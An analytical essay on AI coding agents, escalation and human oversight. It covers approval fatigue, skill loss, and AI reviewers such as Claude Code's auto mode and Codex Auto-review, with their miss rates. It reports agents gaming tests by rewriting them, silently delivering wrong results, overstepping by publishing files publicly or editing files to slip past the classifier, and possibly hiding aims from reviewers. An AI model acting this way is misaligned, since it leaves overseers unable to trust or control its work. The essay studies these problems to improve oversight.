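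We also can't tell from the reports how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, because testers look for failures, often by setting tasks that tempt a model to break the rules. But they found it in leading models from a company that was trying to prevent it, and testers can report only the cases they notice.

### Training agents to ask

Different training might reduce agents' silence if training is what causes it. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the leading ones, for asking about the planted gaps and nothing else. Their score combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant, so an agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software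 tasks.

Suri and colleagues trained two small versions of Qwen2.5 to choose between asking, using a tool, declining and answering directly. They multiplied the reward for correctly using a tool by the agent's certainty, and the reward for correctly asking by its uncertainty. The smaller model's accuracy in choosing rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% when they trained it with the same rewards unweighted. But the 65.2% came from the best of three training runs, and on a measure that compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions for how much they reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, rather than for how fluent or polite they sound.

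All these methods depend on tasks where the trainer already knows what is missing. In ordinary work nobody has a list of the gaps, so a developer can't directly reward an agent for finding them. Training on planted gaps will help only as far as real gaps resemble the planted ones. A developer could instead require an agent to settle every assumption it has tagged before it releases a result. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* suggests this but doesn't test it, and warns that compulsory questions could add work without improving the result.

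Questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read answers from a language model, some of which contained errors. When the model had asked clarifying questions first, people pointed out the error in 30% of the faulty answers, compared with 38% when it hadn't, and they agreed with the faulty passage more often (66% against 57%). With 180 faulty answers in each group, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. If they are real, an agent that asks good questions may make its remaining errors harder to find, because people trust the result more.

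Simulated users can mislead agents too. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the answers that agents received conflicted with the task, and agents averaged 0.14 after such an answer, compared with 0.29 otherwise. On the same task, four models did better in cases where they asked a question than in cases where they didn't, and five did worse.

### Finding exceptions from outside

Like Taylor's assistant, a company can compare results with a standard instead of waiting for an agent to report exceptions. It can run tests on code, check that the totals in a report match the accounts, and compare the files an agent changed with those it had permission to change. It can also withhold access, so that an agent can't delete a database without asking first.

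Outside checks have an advantage over random audits because they direct people to the results most likely to be wrong. Suppose that automatic checks flag 24 of the 30 silent errors in the opening example, and wrongly flag 42 of the 850 good results. A person who examines the 66 flagged cases finds 24 errors in about 16.5 hours. A random audit of 44 cases takes 11 hours and finds one or two.

The checks also change what training rewards. If they catch 80% of wrong results, an agent that knows its result is wrong gets an expected reward of −0.6 (1 − 2 × 0.8) for delivering it and 0.3 for asking. An agent that is unsure would still deliver its result unless the chance of error was above about 44%, so a company would also need to change the rewards.

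Another AI system can do some of the checking. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) used a small model to score how likely a larger agent's output was, and used those scores to predict whether the agent would fail. This method doesn't rely on the agent's own opinion of its work. Blocking actions that scored badly cut execution errors by six to eight percentage points for agents running on Qwen3-Coder-480B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

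A check finds only the kinds of error its designer anticipated, and the flawed fruit-fly analysis passed its test. In the example, the 814 cases that pass the checks would still include six silent errors that the checks can't detect. A 5% random audit of these cases would find one of the errors about every three rounds, so a company would have to keep auditing for months to learn what its checks miss.

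## What happens to people who see only the exceptions?

Every audit, automatic check and escalated question ends with a person deciding whether something is wrong. Most of the calculations so far depend on that person deciding correctly. But people stop looking closely when nearly everything they see is fine, and over the years they may lose the knowledge that made them good judges.

### One dangerous command

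Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct test of attention. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, approving or rejecting an agent's actions as usual. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

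Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's AI reviewer, a second system that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

| | AI reviewer blocked it | AI reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

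Anthropic sells the product that did better. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the AI reviewer blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they risked nothing of their own by approving. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously damaging action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the AI reviewer. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

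In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But people reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes a whole approach, and users are well placed to judge whether it is what they want. Judging the single command in a permission prompt takes technical knowledge and some effort.

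Even someone who reads a command may not learn much from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of file problems, of which 105 involved the user's review. In 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

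*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

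A system that learns from approvals can make this worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so if an agent turns 20 approvals into a standing rule, that rule may not match what its user wants.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

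The asking threshold compares the cost of a question with the loss it might prevent, so it depends on how many errors people catch. Let r be the share that they catch. Asking costs A and still leaves an expected loss of e × (1 − r) × L, so it is better than going ahead only when

e > A / (r × L).

The earlier version of the rule added people's error rate to the threshold because they sometimes gave wrong answers. A person who misses an error in an approval prompt only leaves the agent's mistake in place, so this version divides the threshold by the catch rate instead.

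| Share of errors the person catches | Threshold for a 60-minute mistake | Threshold for a 40-hour mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 17% | 49% | 1.2% |
| 13.6% | 61% | 1.5% |
| 5% | Never worth asking | 4.2% |

If people catch only 13.6% of mistakes, an agent should ask about a decision that could lose 60 minutes only if the decision is more likely wrong than right. Asking is still worthwhile for very serious mistakes, because catching even one in seven of them prevents a lot of harm.

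These thresholds assume that a question takes five minutes, and someone who spent five minutes on a command would probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the person glances at each command for ten seconds, the threshold for a 60-minute mistake rises from 0.3% when they catch every dangerous command to only 2% when they catch 13.6%. However, an agent that needs approval for everything sends a prompt for every action. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the person spends nearly three hours reading prompts for each dangerous one. They spend about 20 hours for each one they catch at a catch rate of 13.6%, and about 56 hours at 5%.

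### A reviewer who gets tired

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of questions. Each question after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%.

Suppose C is 25 and an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. A filter ranks the actions by risk and sends the riskiest to the reviewer in random order. The filter's accuracy is invented for this example.

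| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Caught by the reviewer, on average | Dangerous actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Sending the reviewer too few actions lets the filter's mistakes through, and sending too many wears the reviewer out. Turan found the same pattern with 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. With C at 25, harm was lowest when 64% of the actions went to the reviewer. That let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the reviewer got every action. With C at 50, harm was lowest at 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the reviewer got every action.

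The study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and he says that the result follows from it. He labelled the actions himself. To see whether others would agree on which actions are risky, he had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer judged 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe.

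The best shares are also high because two-thirds of Turan's actions were ones a person should approve or block. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best share would probably be much lower.

Turan also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous actions even early on. Suppose that reviewers catch 17% in the first 50 actions they review and 5% after that. They would then catch about 1.5 of the example's ten dangerous actions if they saw 50 actions, and 1.1 if they saw all 100. Showing them fewer actions would still help, but only slightly, because most of the misses aren't due to fatigue.

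### Looking for something rare

Psychologists have a likely explanation for the rest, which is that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. In the first experiments, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in real cancer screening and baggage checks.

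Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare problems. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured it in 60 people as they searched for targets that were either common or rare, and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Approving commands isn't the same as searching a picture, but Anthropic's testers faced a similar problem, with one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People did much better in a study where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those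 seven. That is more than four times the testers' rate, although the people and tasks were different too.

Yan's experiment also included something close to management by exception. One group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, though the conditions differed in several ways and Yan can't say which difference mattered.

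These results suggest that people will judge an agent's escalated cases fairly attentively if it escalates well, because bad cases are then common in the queue. In the earlier example, 70 of the 120 escalated cases would otherwise have gone wrong. But silent errors are rare in the work the agent delivers as finished, about 3% in that example and under 1% after automatic checks, so a person who audits that work is looking for a rare target. If auditors miss 30% of the errors in front of them, the 5% audit finds about one error on average instead of 1.5.

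### Consent and exception in aviation

Aviation researchers have for decades studied management by consent, in which the automation must get a person's approval before it acts, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the person steps in.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots. Most of them strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when they had little time or a heavy workload, or when the task mattered less. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

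Consent doesn't guarantee that a pilot understands what the automation is about to do. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out wrongly. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were worst at noticing when the automation had carried out an instruction wrongly, which is the kind of mistake that someone approving an agent's commands needs to catch.

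In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people control up to four simulated drones. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. The result may not hold for larger numbers, since overseeing a dozen agents is far more demanding than controlling four drones.

Management by exception makes it hard to time interventions well. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a plan to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers dealt only with exceptions. They explained the future rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, and gave them incidents to resolve together. Controllers found it hard to intervene early, because they had little evidence to justify it and it added to their workload. Intervening late was just as hard, because they had to take over a situation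 that might be getting worse. Having a computer flag exceptions didn't solve this, because it typically flagged them too early or too late.

Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, where the agents in charge aren't coping with it. For a coding agent, a failing test is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if the agent keeps rewriting the test until it passes. A person can tell the two apart only by following how the agent responds, and Dekker and Woods cite research showing that effective supervisors look for such information instead of waiting for reports. This is a difficulty for management by exception, because a manager who has to keep looking saves much less attention.

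### Where supervisors learn their trade

Garicano has remarked that real problem solvers, unlike those in his basic model, often learn by doing the lower jobs first. Law firm partners, for example, were once associates. If agents take over the associates' work, the firm still needs partners but loses the work that used to train them.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a version of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a process where little happens, and they lose the skill of running it if they rarely do so. They also need more skill than before, because they take over only when something is wrong. Operators at the time could manage because they had learned by running the plants by hand, but she warned that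 later generations wouldn't have that experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, since they would give people the least practice.

Two economic models examine who will pay for that training.

Garicano and Luis Rayo start from an old bargain in which trainees pay for their training by working for less than they produce. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI can do the menial work that trainees used to offer, which leaves them less to exchange for training. It can also make training more valuable by making fully trained people more productive. The outcome depends on the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, according to *Training in the Age of AI*, the abstract of their paper. If this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is sure to stay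 as profitable as before.

A stripped-down calculation shows where this number comes from:

1. The trainee works unpaid but can leave at any time and earn whatever they can already produce. To keep them, the senior has to teach just fast enough for their output to grow at the interest rate, i.
2. If training lasts T years and ends at output X, the trainee has to start at X × exp(−iT). After discounting, each year's work is worth that same amount to the senior, so the total is T × X × exp(−iT).
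3. This is largest when T = 1/i, which means that the trainee starts at X/e, or 37% of full output.

AI affects this bargain only if it can produce more than that 37% by itself, because the trainee then has to start at a higher level and has less left to learn. At an interest rate of 10%, the best training period is ten years. If the ratio falls to 2, training shortens to 6.9 years and the senior earns 6% less from it. The loss then grows faster, and at a ratio of 1.2 training lasts only 1.8 years and the senior earns 59% less. If AI also raised a trained person's output by half, the senior would still gain from training at a ratio of 2.

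Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who learn by working beside an expert and become as skilled as that expert. In the model, automation reduces the number of novices each expert needs. This raises output immediately, but some novices move from the best experts to weaker ones.

Suppose six novices start work, four with an expert whose skill is 10 and two with one whose skill is 6, and each novice reaches their expert's skill. The next generation's average skill is 8.7. If automation means the better expert needs only two novices and the other four go to the weaker one, the average falls to 7.3, though all six still have jobs. Novices would pay to stay with the better expert, but they have no money and can't borrow against skills they haven't acquired. Ide adds that automation could instead raise average skill if it let the best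 experts supervise many more projects, and so more novices. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but there is little direct evidence yet on where the displaced novices go.

Both models measure the damage in lost income, and neither is about oversight. But someone who has to judge an agent's rarest and hardest cases needs the same expertise, and a firm that finds training unprofitable won't train people just to improve oversight unless something forces it to.

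### Has anyone measured skill loss?

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot adenomas (growths that can become cancer) during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after the change. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports that the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it.

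The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in all four clinics, though by very different amounts. The doctors found eight cancers afterwards, up from six, but those numbers are too small to mean much.

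The study compares two periods of a few months each and has no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. It also covers only one AI system. If AI was the cause, the speed of the change is worrying, because it took only months and these doctors were very experienced.

Randomized trials have studied how people learn a skill rather than how they lose one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% worse on an exam they took unaided. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in a study at Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who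 used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. Salerno and colleagues cite a similar pattern among students using coding agents, who completed their first tasks better but understood the code less well. These tests all came soon after the practice, so they don't show what happens over a career.

Programmers disagree about how much it matters if using AI erodes their skills. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, some described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well takes the very skills that may fade from using it. One said that debugging by hand used to teach people how a whole system worked, because they read so much that was irrelevant to the bug. Others weren't worried. One thought the skills could be recovered if needed, and another doubted that coding would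 ever return to what it was. Staff gave these answers to their employer and were not anonymous.

Most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, and few miss it. They stopped because the tools that took over the job almost never get it wrong. Agents still make mistakes that somebody has to notice, so this precedent supports the optimists only once agents' work no longer needs checking.

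### What might help

One proposal is to mix practice cases into the queue, so that bad cases are no longer rare. Airports use a similar method when they project images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, adding about 110 harmless fakes that look dangerous would raise the share of bad cases to a tenth. At ten seconds per command, the fakes would add 18 minutes to the nearly three hours needed to review the real commands. The company could also use the fakes to measure what share of bad cases its reviewers catch, which it needs to know to set the asking threshold.

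The evidence on whether this makes people more alert is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done worked, and it also led people to report more targets that weren't there. An agent's supervisor would similarly block more harmless actions, which is usually a less serious mistake than approving a dangerous one.

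People could also rotate, handing over approvals before their attention fades and spending part of their time doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI, and some of Anthropic's engineers already do certain tasks by hand to stay sharp. It is not known how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each after the AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. Working by hand also leaves less time for oversight, so someone who spends a tenth of their time on it answers for about a tenth fewer agents.

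Better-prepared questions would make each decision easier. A prompt could state that a command will delete 1,200 files with no backup, instead of showing the command. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the agent is allowed to take an action, whether the action is reversible and whether it matches what the user intended. They also want people to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent denied one request may try the same thing another way. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are limited, observable or reversible.

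A clearer description helps only if it is true. If an agent has misunderstood the task, its description of an action will reflect that misunderstanding, so the software that runs the command should determine and report the command's effects. Even with plain descriptions of everyday actions, Yan's participants approved much of the overreach.

None of these measures trains new supervisors. For that, Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to lower pay for a period after their training, or that governments could subsidize the training with grants or loans, though both would be expensive. He would prefer that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the level of AI. That would shorten the part of training that firms no longer have a reason to pay for, but it assumes that universities can teach what people used to learn on the job.

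## Can AI reviewers handle most of the exceptions?

AI reviewers already settle nearly all the approval requests that used to interrupt people, and they catch more dangerous commands than people who have stopped reading the prompts. They also miss between about a tenth and four-fifths of dangerous actions, depending on the test, and they can't answer questions about what a person wants.

### Another layer

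When the people at the top of a knowledge hierarchy get too many questions, Garicano's solution is to add another layer beneath them. If that layer settles nine in ten questions, only a tenth reach the top, though these will probably be the hardest.

The simplest way to do this with AI is a model cascade, in which a cheap model tries every query and passes the ones it is unsure about to a stronger, more expensive model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *FrugalGPT* (2023) that a cascade could match GPT-4's performance, then the best available, at up to 98% lower cost.

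Suppose the cheap model costs one cent per query and the strong one 20 cents. Sending 1,000 queries to the strong model costs $200. If the cheap model tries them all and passes up 200, the total is $50. But some of the cheap model's answers to the other 800 will be wrong. If 30 of those are mistakes the strong model would have avoided, the company saves $5 per extra mistake, so the cascade is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than that. Like Garicano's workers, the cheap model has to pass up the problems it can't solve.

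An AI reviewer has the different job of deciding whether an agent may go ahead, and it doesn't need to know more than the agent does. Anthropic first ran its reviewer on Sonnet 4.6, even when the agent was the more capable Opus 4.6. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They argue that the more important difference between agent and reviewer is that training pushes the agent to finish its task, so it may treat an approval request as one more obstacle.

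### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewer as an optional preview for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away. It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Claude Code deals with each action in this order:

1. It applies any rules that the user or their company has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. It suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
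2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits later and undo them.
3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way to an approval.
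4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and has to find a safer route or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

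Some sessions have no user to ask. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A run can therefore meet several exceptions and finish without any of them reaching a person at the time.

The classifier is itself a small cascade. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block an action, a second stage reasons about the same evidence and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user didn't want.

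| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 in 10,000 actions to about 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions the quick first stage had stopped. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

### The production comparison

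Anthropic found that serious unrequested harm was rarer in auto mode than with manual approval (2.4% of flagged sessions against 6.3%), but this result depends on how it chose and graded the sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 0 meant something easy to reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company.

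The two percentages are the shares of sessions with unrequested harm scored 7 or higher. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, so auto mode would have been slightly worse. If the systems had flagged the same share of both, auto mode would have been much better.

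Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. Willison is convinced that an AI reviewer is better than asking people to click through prompts all day, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

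### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. It must ask for approval to do anything else. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve the request.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three went to the user. At ten seconds per prompt, a user would need two hours to answer all 720 prompts but half a minute to answer three.

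OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation from spring 2026, describes a design that differs from Anthropic's in several ways. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, most edits in the project folder, and whatever the user's rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
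| When the reviewer has refused too often | Three times in a row or 20 in a session | Three times in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | The user approves actions by hand | Codex stops the agent's turn |

Anthropic's classifier got worse at spotting dangerous actions when it also received the agent's messages and results, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's account of events influenced it. OpenAI's reviewer receives that material and can also look things up. Neither company has published a test showing which design is better.

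OpenAI presents its reviewer's 99.1% approval rate as evidence that the reviewer doesn't get in the way, while Anthropic takes people's 97% approval rate as a sign that many of them click without reading. Nearly all the requests are harmless in both cases, so either a careful or a careless reviewer could have such a high approval rate. The number of mistakes among the 713 approvals matters more, but OpenAI doesn't report it. On artificial cases of agents going too far, its reviewer refused 90.3%.

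Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. It doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, and a model that was hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless. In addition to the reviewer, OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox and blocks network destinations that it doesn't want Codex to reach.

### What reviewers miss

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear out old test data without saying how old. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

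One reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Agents that couldn't use the normal command for a job often edited the underlying file instead, with the same effect. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
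|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, commands from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real actions |
| Auto-review, OpenAI's artificial cases | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | 31.9% of those it reviewed |

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested an early version. Still, ambiguous requests are the ones an agent should escalate, so a reviewer that does well on clear cases may be weakest on the real exceptions.

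A reviewer may also lack the information it needs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in one project it removes only temporary files and in another it removes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen, however cautious it is.

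Their system, Caper, runs the command in a closed-off copy of the workspace and records what changes. It gives the reviewer a short report of the effects, then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair used the same command, but it did damage in only one. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With it, the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless commands and 84.3% of the harmful ones.

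On a separate set of 682 tasks, agents did harm in 19.7% with no review, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The auto mode test used other companies' models as agent and reviewer, so it doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. Caper can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email, so it has to block network access while it tests a command.

### When two checks are no better than one

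An obvious way to catch more bad actions is to add a second reviewer. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) analyzes the trade-off by comparing hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several people can approve it. Suppose each reviewer passes 10% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad actions that go through | Good actions blocked |
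|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either can approve, independent errors | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two copies with identical judgement | 10% | 5% |

Auto mode's two stages work like a polyarchy, because an action runs if either stage allows it. This explains why adding the second stage reduced needless blocks and increased misses. Anthropic could reverse the effect by requiring both stages to approve, but then auto mode would block at least 8.5% of harmless actions. OpenAI made a similar choice with its AI code reviewer, accepting somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a check that raises too many false alarms.

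The 1% figure assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If their errors have a correlation of r, the share of bad actions that both pass is 0.01 + 0.09r. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5%. Two copies of one model that read the same transcript are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and so are an agent and a reviewer from the same model family. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tested Claude models as reviewers of faulty code, raises this problem about its own method, because Claude models also coded the results and AI evaluators can favour work that resembles their own.

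In Anthropic's tester study, the dangerous commands that the AI reviewer would have let through seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The testers rejected only six of these 116 commands, but would have rejected about 16 if their judgement had been independent of the reviewer's. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, as Caper does, may help more than choosing a different kind of reviewer, such as a person.

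### What gets lost between layers

Agents also hand work to other agents, so an instruction may pass through several layers, losing some of its original intent at each, before an agent acts on it. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this kind of loss to explain why firms can't grow without limit. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, 73% of the original intention survives three layers and 53% survives six.

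Something similar can happen in Claude Code. When an agent delegates to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so whatever it asks for looks as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user said, and reviews the work when it comes back. Information can also be lost within a single session. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier will enforce that only while the message remains in the transcript. Claude Code shortens long transcripts, which may remove the message, whereas a written rule would still apply.

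The loss compounds only if each layer works from the previous layer's version. If three agents each read the user's original instructions and carry out 90% of them, the third still carries out 90%.

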